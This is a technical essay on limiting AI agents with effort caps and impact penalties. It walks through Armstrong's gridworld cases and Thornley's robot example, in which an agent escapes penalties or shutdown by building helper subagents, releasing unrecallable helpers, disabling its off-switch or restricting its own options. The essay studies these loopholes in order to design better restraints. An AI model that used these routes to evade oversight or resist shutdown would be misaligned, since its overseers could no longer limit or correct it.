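One of Thornley's own examples shows a restraint failing to pass from an agent to a machine that it builds. The agent earns a dollar in each of the first two steps, and a coin toss decides what happens next. One result means that it earns nothing in the third step and is then shut down. The other makes a shutdown before the third step likely, but brings three dollars if the agent survives. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the early shutdown for it. The agent compares its options for each possible time of shutdown and ignores how likely each time is. If shutdown comes early, it has earned two dollars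 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, its expected earnings are

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = 2.5 without the robot, and

(0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 ≈ 3.3 with it.

It therefore builds the robot, although it would not resist shutdown itself once it had seen the coin.

Thornley thinks this is unlikely to be serious in practice. The agent has to be able to commit the robot in advance, and building it takes resources that could have gone towards the agent's goal, so the agent won't build it if it takes too many. An agent that doesn't mind being shut down also has no reason to use resources to hide what it builds, so its helpers are easy to notice. An agent with an effort cap, by contrast, has a reason to use some of its effort to hide its helpers if the reference is still out of reach and the overseers would remove any helpers they found.

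## The subagent problem for impact measures, and how the effort cap compares

Helpers also undermine impact measures, which are a more ambitious restraint than an effort cap. An impact measure penalizes an agent for how far it changes the world, or its own power over the world, relative to some baseline. Researchers who study these penalties have shown in detail how an agent could escape them by building a helper. Their examples help separate the weaknesses of limiting effort from those that any rule about a single agent may share.

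### Penalising changes in power

An action that takes little effort can still matter a great deal, and one sign of this is that it changes what the agent could do next. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty on that idea. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the agent's task. For auxiliary goal *i*, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible. The penalty adds up how far these values differ from their values if the agent does nothing, which the formula writes as ∅:

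penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its task and λ is the weight on the penalty. Turner and colleagues call the method attainable utility preservation.

Suppose the agent in the heated room has one auxiliary goal, to make the room as warm as possible, scored by how many degrees above the outdoor temperature the room settles. With hot water alone, the best possible score is 12. Buying the 8 °C electric heater raises it to 20, so the penalty is 8, or 0.67 after dividing by 12. Opening the valve fully adds no penalty, because the best possible score is still 12. An effort cap, by contrast, limits use of the valve but not the purchase, apart from whatever effort the buying takes.

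The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be shut down will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling its off-switch increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would allow that. Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, simple simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. Each had a different side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. With randomly generated auxiliary goals, the full method avoided the side effect in all five. A variant that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch.

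### Compared with doing nothing

A designer can define the "doing nothing" baseline in more than one way, and the choice matters for helpers. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the options in two worlds with conveyor belts. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the belt before a customer can eat it, because eating it would be an irreversible change from that state.

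The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the robot leaves the sushi alone because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt has a reason to put the vase back afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the robot.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. Saving the vase counts toward the penalty once, and the robot has no reason to undo it. The penalty formula above uses this baseline.

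Looking only one step ahead misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and its auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would make it 250. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which uses a model to simulate the agent doing nothing after either choice and compares the values at a later step.

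*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that inaction is still a common reference point in work on side effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version partly because it gives no penalty for not acting. An agent with a helper can exploit this lack of penalty.

### Lost options and billions of variables

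Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises an agent for losing options. The reachability of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor. The penalty is the average, over all states y, of

max(0, reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the current state).

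If the agent pushes a box into a corner, it can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so it receives a larger penalty than for pushing the box along a wall-free path. It receives no penalty for gaining options.

An older proposal ignores the agent's abilities and looks at the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest describing the world by a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this "twenty billion questions". The AI's start signal passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, so there is a tiny chance that the AI never switches on. If v is one possible combination of values for all the quantities, the penalty is the largest value, over every v, of

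|P(v if the AI is on) − P(v if the AI is off)|.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe attainable utility and relative reachability as indexical, because both depend on what one agent can attain. Twenty billion questions is non-indexical. If the temperature of the heated room is one of its variables, a 10 °C change counts the same whether the agent, a helper or the building manager caused it. An effort cap is indexical, like the first two measures, because it limits only one agent's output.

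### A helper that waits two turns

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, examines how these penalties cope with helpers, using a gridworld of his own. The agent moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it, including the parts of a helper. It earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. There is one auxiliary goal, which pays 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. Nobody needs the red button pressed. It is there so that the penalty can track how easily the agent could get it pressed. (In an earlier version, the agent could reach the red button only by first gaining the power to teleport anywhere, so a penalty on getting closer to it kept the agent weak.)

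The agent starts eight turns from the red button, and each turn of delay multiplies a reward by γ. V, the most reward it can expect from the auxiliary goal, is therefore γ⁸ at the start. If γ is 0.9, V is 0.43 at the start and 0.48 one step closer to the button.

Under the stepwise baseline, a step towards the red button changes V and incurs a penalty, but building a helper need not. The agent assembles the helper without legs and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then do anything. It then attaches the legs and switches the helper on. Throughout, the agent's quickest way to get the red button pressed is to walk there itself, because the helper starts beside it and waits two turns. V therefore does not change, and the agent incurs no penalty.

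After that, the agent does nothing forever. The penalty under the stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero wherever the helper goes. In the version with teleporters, the helper walks straight to one and becomes as powerful as that world allows.

Armstrong also gave a general argument that covers any number of auxiliary goals. Suppose the agent can build the helper in a single action, and the helper can see what the agent does next. If the agent starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the helper takes itself apart. Otherwise it carries on with its own plans. Each Qᵢ assumes that the agent will go on to pursue goal *i*, and in that case the helper disappears, so

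Qᵢ(s, build) = Qᵢ(s, ∅)

for every *i*, and the penalty is zero. The agent never does pursue an auxiliary goal, so the helper survives. Armstrong thought the assumption of a single action was the easiest part to criticise, because a real agent would have to avoid the penalty at each stage of the building.

Inaction rollouts make the trick harder. If the model continues each branch with the agent following some other policy, the helper can preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent follows that policy and do as it likes otherwise. The agent actually does nothing, so the helper is free to act. But if the rollout policy is inaction, the agent's real behaviour matches the rollout, so the helper cannot tell them apart and has to stay restrained. Armstrong treats this case as an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the helper.

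Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents inaction rollouts, so those agents were less exposed than the one-step formula suggests. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that those rollouts compare the two branches at a single later step and miss anything that happens after it. A helper told to wait until after that step would seem to escape again. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the branches at every later step, which rules out this kind of delay.

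### Setting the helper free

The inaction baseline is more robust. In this gridworld nothing happens unless the agent acts, so the baseline value of V is always 0.43. How much the agent can gain from a helper then depends on whether the penalty applies to gaining or losing power.

Suppose it applies only to gains:

D = max(0, V − γ⁸).

The agent has to stay at least eight squares from the red button. It can still reach the blue button through a winding corridor, but this takes 28 turns, and at γ = 0.9 the reward is worth only 0.05 by then. A helper can take the short route in nine turns. If the agent needs five turns to build it, the reward comes after 14 turns and is worth 0.23. Building the helper is worthwhile whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns.

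On the way, the helper passes right beside the red button and could press it on its next turn. But V describes what would happen if the agent began to pursue the auxiliary goal from its starting place, which is still eight turns away from the button, so V stays at 0.43. The agent avoids the penalty only if it gives up control of the helper. If the helper would obey when the agent shouted "go south", V would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47.

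The helper is still partly constrained. If the short corridor runs over the red button, V rises towards 1 as the helper approaches, because the agent would only need to wait. The helper then has to go the long way round. In Armstrong's account, the agent must avoid gaining the power to press the button, while the helper must only avoid pressing it. He illustrates the difference with an auxiliary goal that gives reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The helper can walk onto the button, pause for one extra turn and walk on without affecting V. The agent could not take that route itself, because V is calculated as if the agent would stay on the button for an odd number of turns.

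Under a penalty on lost power, an obedient helper serves the agent better than an independent one. In another layout, the agent is 15 turns from the red button, so V is 0.21, and it must give up its own legs to make a helper that can walk. If the helper is independent, the agent can no longer get the button pressed, and V falls to zero. The helper could keep V up by heading for the red button, but the button works only once, so V drops to zero after the helper arrives. If the helper is obedient, the agent can order it onto the red button at any time, so V stays high while the agent sends it past the red button to the blue one. This does not defeat the penalty's purpose, because the agent has kept the ability that the penalty protects.

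If the penalty covers both gains and losses, as in attainable utility preservation, the helper has to balance the two. In Armstrong's example, the helper that has the agent's legs must be ready to press the red button on command, but must take exactly as long as the agent originally would have. He compares this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. With many auxiliary goals, the helper must maintain many such balances at once. Armstrong expects an intelligent helper to manage this, and notes that the agent only needs to lower its penalty, not bring it close to zero.

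His conclusions for the three measures were:

| Measure | Can the agent build a helper? | Does it escape under the inaction baseline? | Does it escape under the stepwise baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

The stepwise baseline fails even for twenty billion questions, because an idle agent makes no difference at the current step, no matter how many variables on the list its helper is changing. The inaction baseline compares those variables with their values in a world without the agent, so every change to them counts, including the helper's.

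The "No" for relative reachability needs a qualification. Naiff and Goel argue that a helper does not directly break a penalty on lost options but gaining power does, because a powerful enough agent can act drastically and still be able to reach the states it could reach before. An agent that is free to build an obedient and very powerful helper might therefore satisfy the penalty while doing a lot of damage.

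### Boulders and self-imposed limits

An obvious repair is to add the helper's power to the agent's. A helper next to the red button could turn south, and the agent could have programmed it to do so. Armstrong thinks this combined power is very hard to define, because someone would first have to say what counts as a helper. The agent might build a device that has no policy and only goes straight ahead, or it might roll a boulder down the corridor. A boulder cannot decide to go south, because its momentum determines its path, but a helper's program determines its path just as firmly. If the penalty counts what the helper could have done under a different program, it is hard to explain why it should not count where the boulder would have gone after a different push.

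Armstrong sees helpers as one example of a more general loophole. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions". Suppose the agent can make itself unable to turn while walking. It can then walk down the short corridor past the red button without gaining the ability to press it. V stays low, and the agent reaches the blue button without a helper.

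In his most extreme example, the agent is shut in a box inside its helper. The helper has promised to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise, which keeps every measured ability at the right level. In practice, the helper is the same agent with fewer restrictions.

The helper may also be a person. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could avoid the penalty by persuading a human to do what it wants. People also make the repair riskier, because the penalty cannot distinguish a person from a helper. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested deleting the comparison with inaction, Qᵢ(s, ∅), from the penalty, but saw that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people nearby from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

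### Turner's reply and later proposals

Turner agreed that the examples showed something important. He thought the agent had made the formal measure of its power stop matching its actual power, and that this was a design flaw that a better definition might fix. When a reader suggested that impact measures would need rules about who is responsible for what, Turner called responsibility a red herring.

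In 2020 he proposed using the agent's own goal as the only auxiliary goal. In Armstrong's gridworld, the helper keeps the agent's ability at one goal low while the agent achieves another. If both goals are the same, Turner argued, a helper that keeps the measured ability down also keeps the agent from getting what it wants. His revised penalty ignores immediate reward and applies only to gains:

λ × max(0, E[V after a] − E[V after ∅]) / (V now − Q(now, ∅)).

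V is now the most the agent could expect from its own goal. The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step, and it keeps the penalty from fading when the differences are small. In the gridworld with the off-switch, the agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less under a simple version of the original method, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the revised version.

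Armstrong found a way around this as well. Suppose it takes N turns to build a helper. If the agent finishes on time, the helper restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the goal. If the agent is a turn late, the helper pursues the goal at once. Continuing to build is therefore worth exactly as much as pausing at every turn, so the difference in the formula is zero. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty. Turner published this objection along with his proposal. He basically agreed that self-restriction was the fundamental issue. His other improvements had not solved the problem, which he took as some, though not strong, evidence that it was hard.

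Others objected instead that a penalty based only on the agent's own goal cannot discourage it from breaking things unrelated to that goal. Discouraging such damage had been one of the attractions of random auxiliary goals.

Later work has tried to extend the guarantee to helpers. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five utilities in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing its task. For agents that create other agents over many steps, Nayebi proves a bound on the probability of violating any of the safety properties, even if the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly. Helpers must respect shutdown commands, but like the inherited attitude to shutdown that Thornley relies on, this does not limit how much they do in total. The low-impact term also uses the stepwise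 inaction baseline and lets the surroundings carry on as they would, and a helper that is already running would presumably count as part of those surroundings.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) extends a method for making agents accept correction so that it also covers "secondary agents", meaning all the agents that descend from the first. Its analysis assumes that the designer knows which actions create agents that don't accept correction. The designer can then discourage those actions, but the boulder example suggests that identifying them is most of the difficulty.

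*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the agent's own Q-values with scores from outside overseers, which may be smaller models or simple safety checks. This avoids the weakness Armstrong exploited most directly, because the scores need not depend on what the agent would do if it changed goals. An automatic rule raises the penalty's weight after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept the violation rate of a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to a chosen level.

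The guarantee requires that bad outcomes become rare when the agent is cautious enough. At maximum caution, the agent always takes the baseline action, such as deferring or doing nothing. An independent helper could break the guarantee's requirement by continuing to cause harm while the agent that made it does nothing. Raising the weight further would then have no effect, so the overseers would have to catch the helper before the agent released it.

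### An effort cap in the same gridworld

If an energy cap of seven actions replaced the penalty in Armstrong's gridworld, the agent could not walk to the blue button, because even the short route takes about nine. But if it could build a helper in five actions, it would have two left, and the helper's steps to the button would not count toward the agent's cap.

This is a simpler escape than any of Armstrong's. The helper doesn't have to wait two turns, watch what its maker does or keep anybody's abilities in balance, because an effort cap doesn't compare the agent's actions with what it might have done. The helper can also be obedient. The agent can use its last two actions to shout orders, and only those two shouts count toward the cap, whatever the helper does in response. Under the penalty on gained power, the agent would be penalized 0.47 just for being able to give such an order.

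A capped agent therefore has a reason to keep command of its helper, while an agent that wants to avoid a penalty on gained power has to give up command. The capped agent is better off, since it can correct a helper that goes wrong. An overseer who takes control of a capped agent may also be able to recall its helpers through the channel the agent used to command them. Under the penalty on gained power, the helper escapes the measure because no such channel exists, so the penalty rewards the agent for releasing a helper that nobody can recall.

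The effort cap has advantages in measurement. A meter on the valve reads 0.42 even if nobody knows what the room would be like without the controller. Impact measures need a baseline, and inaction is not always a harmless one. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. They also warn that an agent that calculates its impact with its own model of the world has an incentive to alter the model. The designer can instead measure effort with a meter outside the agent.

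A capped agent gains nothing by restricting itself. If it makes itself unable to turn, it still has seven actions, and each step still uses one. The loophole that Armstrong considers fundamental exists because his penalties depend on what the agent could do, whereas a cap depends only on the actions it takes.

The drawback of this simplicity is that a cap on the agent's own effort measures none of the consequences. It doesn't count the gridworld helper crossing the red button, although V rises and the agent is penalized even though it has no control over the helper. Nor does it count the change in temperature when a helper heats the room to 38 °C, which twenty billion questions with an inaction baseline does count.

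| | Cap on the agent's own effort | Attainable utility | Twenty billion questions, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The agent's output | What the agent could achieve | The state of the world |
| Baseline | None | The agent doing nothing | A world where the AI never switched on |
| Agent buys a stronger heater | Counts only the effort of buying | Counts as gained power | Counts if it changes a variable |
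| Agent commands an obedient helper | Counts only the orders | Counts what the agent could order | Counts what the helper changes |
| Agent releases an independent helper | Counts only the building | Mostly misses it | Counts what the helper changes |
| Agent restricts its own future actions | Gains nothing | Can lower the penalty | Gains nothing |

Armstrong and Levinstein describe serious problems with the measure in the last column, even though it looks the best. An extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and then set every variable to its expected value, so the measure has to stop the AI before that point. The designer also has to find a penalty weight that permits useful work. Lowering the weight gradually may not be safe, because the AI could go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in a single step. There may be no safe weight if even the news that the AI had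 done something would change the world too much. They add that many AIs, each with a low impact, could have a large impact together. Giving every helper its own effort cap has a similar problem.

### Which is harder to repair

The effort cap fails because its total is incomplete. If the designer can count a helper's effort toward its maker's total, the total becomes correct again. This requires no new concept, because energy adds up the same way for a motor, a robot or a person. The same method works for a rolling boulder, which has no policy but releases a definite amount of energy that the designer can count without considering what the boulder might have decided.

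A complete total of attainable utility is hard even to define, because the designer would have to say which objects count as helpers, what each could achieve under programs it does not have, and which of those programs the agent could have chosen. Counting too little leaves the loophole open, while counting too much gives the agent a reason to keep people weak. Even a perfect account of helpers would not close the self-restriction loophole, which needs no helper. The penalty on an agent's power is therefore harder to repair than the effort cap.

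However, to repair the cap, somebody has to decide whose effort is whose. The reader whom Turner answered about responsibility had asked who is to blame when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. A pooled cap cannot avoid that question when a capped agent hires a contractor who hires two more. Turner hoped that a correct measure of the agent's power would make the question unnecessary, because the agent's power would rise as soon as it could get the vase broken. Nobody has yet found such a measure, but tracing effort through several layers of people and programs may also be impossible in practice.

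The repaired cap would also achieve less than a working penalty on gained power. Even if the designer counted every helper's effort correctly toward a pooled cap, the agent could still overheat the room by buying a heater with a higher gain. The penalty would apply when the agent bought that heater.

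## Making the cap cover tools and helpers

The most direct fix is to count every helper's effort against the cap of the agent that made it, so that the agent can share its allowance among helpers but can't increase it by making more of them. The same problem arose in operating systems long before AI agents, because a program that has used up its share of a computer's resources can start another program. This gets around one set of Linux's limits but not another.

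### Process limits and control groups

Linux calls a running program a process, and a process can start others by copying itself. The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* describes limits that apply to each process separately and that a new process inherits from its parent. One of them caps processor time, a measure of computational effort. An ordinary process can lower its hard limit but not raise it, so it cannot remove the cap.

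Copies multiply this limit as they did the effort cap. If the limit is 60 seconds, 111 processes may use 6,660 seconds, nearly two hours, without any of them breaking it. Another setting restricts how many processes a user can have at once. If that number is 20, the processes alive at any moment can use 20 minutes in total, but a new one can start whenever one ends. On a machine with 20 processors, processes replaced in this way could use 480 hours of processor time a day.

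Control groups, or cgroups, apply one limit to a whole family of processes. The Linux Programmer's Manual page *cgroups(7)* explains that a new process automatically joins its parent's group, and that groups can contain smaller groups, which cannot exceed the limits above them. If the designer allows a group half a second of processor time per second, its processes share at most 12 hours a day, however many there are. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* describes a similar limit on the number of processes. Each group's count includes the groups inside it, and any attempt to start a process beyond the limit fails.

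The limit on processor time caps the group's combined rate of use, so the group gets another 12 hours the next day. To cap the total, a supervising program could add up the group's use, which Linux can record, and freeze the group when the total gets too high. Freezing a group also suspends any groups inside it, so the overseer can halt every helper at once.

The weakness is that a process's group depends on what started it, and a process can delegate work without starting the helper itself. If it uses the machine's job scheduler to run a program at midnight, that program joins the scheduler's group. Work sent to another computer falls outside these groups altogether. The designer must also withhold permission to edit the membership files, or a process could move itself to a group with looser limits.

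### Budgets that helpers have to share

Several papers from 2026 apply the same principle to AI agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with an incident from late 2025, when two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill was $47,000. Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract that limits its tokens, calls, money and time. An agent may issue contracts to helpers, but their combined budgets may not exceed its own.

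*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts what the parent uses itself. If agent A has budget B_A and direct cost c_A, the rule is

c_A + (the sum of its helpers' budgets) ≤ B_A.

An agent without helpers uses no more than its budget. An agent with helpers uses c_A plus what its helpers use, and this total is at most B_A if each helper keeps to its own budget. Repeating this step up the tree shows that the whole family stays within the first agent's budget. Suppose an agent with a cap of 1 keeps 0.1 for itself and gives ten helpers 0.09 each. Each of them keeps 0.01 and gives ten more helpers 0.008 each. There are again 111 agents, but together they can use at most 1, whereas copied caps would have allowed a total of 111. A program can check the allocation before any agent starts work.

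Ye and Tan tested their rule on 50 research topics, with one agent to gather material, one to analyse it and one to write the report. The helpers' budgets never added up to more than the parent's. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The monitor can count the tokens used by a call to a language model only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but cannot interrupt the current one. If ten helpers each overran by 16,000 tokens, the parent and its helpers would together exceed their cap by 160,000.

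To avoid this, a system can reserve the maximum cost of a call from the budget before the call begins. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this approach after collecting 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets. It prevented overruns in the tests, but the default estimate reserved four to six times what the calls cost, so much of the budget sat unused at any moment. The approach also does not reliably cover models that reason in hidden tokens, because providers bill for these tokens but the usual output limit does not include them.

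Helpers that share a budget can also spend the same money twice. If one dollar is left, two helpers may each check the balance, see that it is enough and spend a dollar. Khan reproduced this race in code that did not coordinate its helpers, and it went over budget in all 30 runs. Three more careful versions never went over, including an ordinary counter that only one helper could use at a time and Khan's own design, in which a program can split a budget or hand it over but the compiler rejects code that tries to duplicate it. The counter works just as well if the programmer remembers to use it correctly, so the advantage of Khan's design is that the compiler catches the mistake when the programmer forgets.

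Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that helpers can overspend a budget even when it was divided correctly. Two helpers have permission to make one payment each. The first sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes the payment failed and returns the permission to the pool. The second helper makes its own payment and then uses the returned permission for another. The first payment then goes through, and the pair has made three payments with permission for two.

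Waiting longer does not solve this, because a payment that failed and a payment whose confirmation is late look the same to the controller. So Zhu and Wang keep counting the permission against the budget until there is proof that the payment happened or never can. If no proof arrives, that part of the budget is lost for good. They prove that the total stays within the budget despite crashes, lost messages and repeated requests, as long as every protected action passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. The proof does not cover an agent that has its own password for the bank, because that agent can go around the gateway.

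### Whose effort counts

Renting a machine is the easy case, since the payment can go through such a gateway. If the agent rents a 300 W server for a day, the designer can count the most energy the server could use, 7.2 kWh, against the agent's cap instead of the tiny effort of placing the order.

Effort is harder to count when the agent persuades a person to act. Suppose the agent emails the building manager, who turns up the boiler and asks two colleagues to do the same in other buildings. The manager might have turned up the boiler anyway. Kinniment's penalty on thinking in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* has the same difficulty, and every simple rule seems to count too little or too much.

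If the designer counts only programs that the agent or its descendants started, the manager's work doesn't count toward the cap, just as it wouldn't under a control group. If the designer counts everything that follows from the agent's actions, the cap can rule out useful work. For example, an agent might spend an hour of computation on a proof that 1,000 engineers then study for ten hours each. The total would be 10,001 hours, so under a cap of 100 hours the agent could publish only proofs that very few people would read.

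A third possibility is to count the difference between the thinking that happens and the thinking that would have happened without the agent. The manager then adds nothing to the total on days when the boiler would have gone up anyway. But this brings back the inaction baseline from impact measures, which requires modeling a world without the agent. It would also let an agent that prevented 10,000 hours of human thinking use an extra 10,000 hours of thinking by helpers. The designer could refuse to subtract the prevented thinking, but would then have to say whose thinking had increased because of the agent and whose had only moved from one task to another.

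One reader of Kinniment's essay considered an agent that wants everything it "creates or helps create" to think efficiently. The reader expected such an agent to be hard to build and perhaps less capable, but thought it might be possible. "Helps create" is the difficult part, because an agent that answers a programmer's question has helped create whatever the programmer builds.

Helpers that outlive the task can escape the cap, because their effort usually stops being counted when the task ends. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude agent software describes a spending cap that covers only the current call. Money spent earlier in a resumed session does not count towards it, and clearing the conversation resets the budget. This is reasonable for controlling the cost of a job, but a cap on an agent's lifetime effort needs a record that survives every restart.

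Reserving the maximum in advance would also work for a long-lived helper. Suppose the agent may use the equivalent of two hours at full opening per day, and wants to start a helper that holds the room at 23 °C for a year. That would use the equivalent of 3,650 hours at full opening, or five years of the agent's allowance. A helper that switches itself off after 4.8 hours would use one day's allowance. The designer deducts the whole amount at the start and returns the unused part once the helper has verifiably stopped, so nobody has to track its use in the meantime.

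However, this works only if somebody can enforce a maximum on the helper's effort. Zhu and Wang offer no hard guarantee for an action without such a maximum. Nobody can state the most that the building manager might do after reading an email, so a designer would have to either forbid the email or accept that some delegated effort goes uncounted.

### Capping the effect

Even a complete count of effort leaves the agent free to buy a heater with a higher gain. The designer could close that route by multiplying each actuator's effort by its gain and capping the total:

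g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … ≤ 12.

A heater with a gain of 30 may then open only to 0.4, and the openings of ten heaters with a gain of 12 each may add up to at most 1. The room stays at or below 30 °C when it is 18 °C outdoors, whatever heaters the agent acquires. But the left-hand side of this formula is T − T_out, the difference between the room's temperature and the temperature it would have with every heater off. The new cap is therefore an impact measure with an inaction baseline, applied to a single variable.

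It also has the usual difficulties of an impact measure. The designer needs to know the gain of every actuator the agent might obtain, including an email. The list of variables must include everything that matters, or an agent with a limit on warmth alone could fill the room with smoke. Reading the thermometer avoids having to know the gains, but the reading includes heat from the weather and the guests as well as from the agent and its helpers. If the rule is that the room must never exceed 30 °C, a hot afternoon can break it before the agent has done anything, and the agent may have a reason to send the guests home. If only the agent's share of the heat counts, somebody has to work out that share, which means deciding whose effects count, just as a limit on effort requires deciding whose effort counts.

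*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) offers a practical version for company software. Each agent gets six ceilings, which cannot rise when it passes authority to a helper. They cover the length of the chain of delegation, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, movement between domains, the cost of computation, and what Muruaga calls the blast radius. Each resource has a blast radius score between 0 and 1. If the ceiling is 1 and the agents so far have used 0.4, the next helper can use a resource with a score of 0.5 but not one with 0.7. Muruaga proved that no agent in a chain can reach resources that the agent before it could not, and the program gave the expected result in all 99 test chains of two to eight steps.

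The theorem covers a single chain. If one agent starts two helpers and each has 0.6 left, they could use 1.2 between them unless both draw on the same record. The record also ends with the session, so an attack that spreads its steps over several sessions should get through, and one did in Muruaga's tests.

The source of the scores matters more for the comparison with impact measures. The infrastructure assigns them at deployment, based on the company's own risk assessment, so the design relies on someone having already judged the impact. That seems workable for a company with a known set of databases and tools, especially since the system refuses any action whose authority it cannot verify. It is less useful to a designer who wants the agent to find new tools for itself, because nobody has scored them yet.

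### Aspirations in place of maximisation

The remaining repairs change the agent's reference rather than its abilities, so that it has less reason to expand those abilities. The most developed version comes from SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig that designs agents to meet an "aspiration" instead of maximising anything. In the basic design, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen number E.

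The agent first uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that it could achieve after each action. This gives each action a feasible range. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. For every action, it finds the value in that action's range that is closest to E.
2. It picks one action whose value, E₋, is no higher than E and another whose value, E₊, is no lower.
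3. It chooses between them at random, taking the second with probability (E − E₋)/(E₊ − E₋). If both values equal E, either action will do.
4. After seeing the result, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position in the new state's range as the chosen value had in the action's range.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent wants apples from a market that sells them in packs of three, and it may buy one pack or two. Walking always works and yields between 3 and 6 apples. Public transport arrives before closing time with probability 2/3, so the expected number is between 2 and 4. Staying at home yields none.

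Suppose E is 2. If the agent compares staying at home with walking, the closest values are 0 and 3, so it walks with probability 2/3 and buys one pack. If it considers public transport, 2 is at the bottom of that action's feasible range, so it takes public transport. If it then arrives in time, its new aspiration is the bottom of the market's range, which is one pack. Both plans average 2 apples, although neither ever produces exactly 2.

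SatisfIA proved that the method meets any aspiration within the initial range if the model of the world is correct. But outcomes can be extreme even when their average meets the aspiration. The project warns of an agent that restores the average global temperature by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the heated room, a coin toss between 18 and 28 °C averages 23 °C. The basic design leaves the choice of the two actions open so that the designer can add safety criteria. A later version accepts an interval instead of a single number, which leaves more plans to choose from.

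However, simple safety criteria did badly in another example, where the agent can harvest or eat up to six apples a day and wants 14 after a week. Under one criterion, the agent preferred actions that kept the aspiration near the middle of what was still feasible, and it harvested six apples on each of the first two days. Under another, it preferred moderate daily amounts, so it did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth and then had to harvest six on each of the last two. Both criteria covered only one step ahead. SatisfIA suggests longer-term criteria, such as how much disorder the agent could cause if it tried. That depends on what one agent could do, so it might not restrain a helper, just as penalties on power did not restrain Armstrong's helpers.

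If the agent's model includes acquiring new tools, an aspiration it can't meet with its existing ones can lead it to escalate. SatisfIA does not discuss this. With hot water alone, the heated room's feasible range is 18 to 30 °C, so an aspiration of 31 °C lies outside it. The agent can detect this before it starts, and the designer could make it stop there and report the problem. But if the model includes buying the 8 °C electric heater, the range extends to 38 °C, and every plan that meets the 31 °C aspiration involves the purchase with at least some probability. An aspiration of 23 °C leaves plenty of plans that use only the existing heater.

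SatisfIA deals with helpers only briefly. When an agent assigns a subtask to another agent, the design treats that agent as part of the environment and its report as an observation. The guarantee then covers the helper's results if the model predicts them correctly, but it doesn't cover the helper's methods. The project's description suggests a further rule against causing other agents to maximise, but puts it outside the project's scope. SatisfIA also assumes a hand-written decision algorithm, so its proofs do not carry over to a language model that learned to make decisions in training.

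### Stopping rules and easy targets

Every contract in Ye and Tan's framework ends in success, in a breach of its limits, at a deadline or by cancellation. In their test on programming problems, one group of agents had at most three rounds of revision and 50,000 tokens, and the other had six rounds and no token limit. The first group used 90% fewer tokens on average and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60% for the second. With 70 problems, that difference was not statistically significant.

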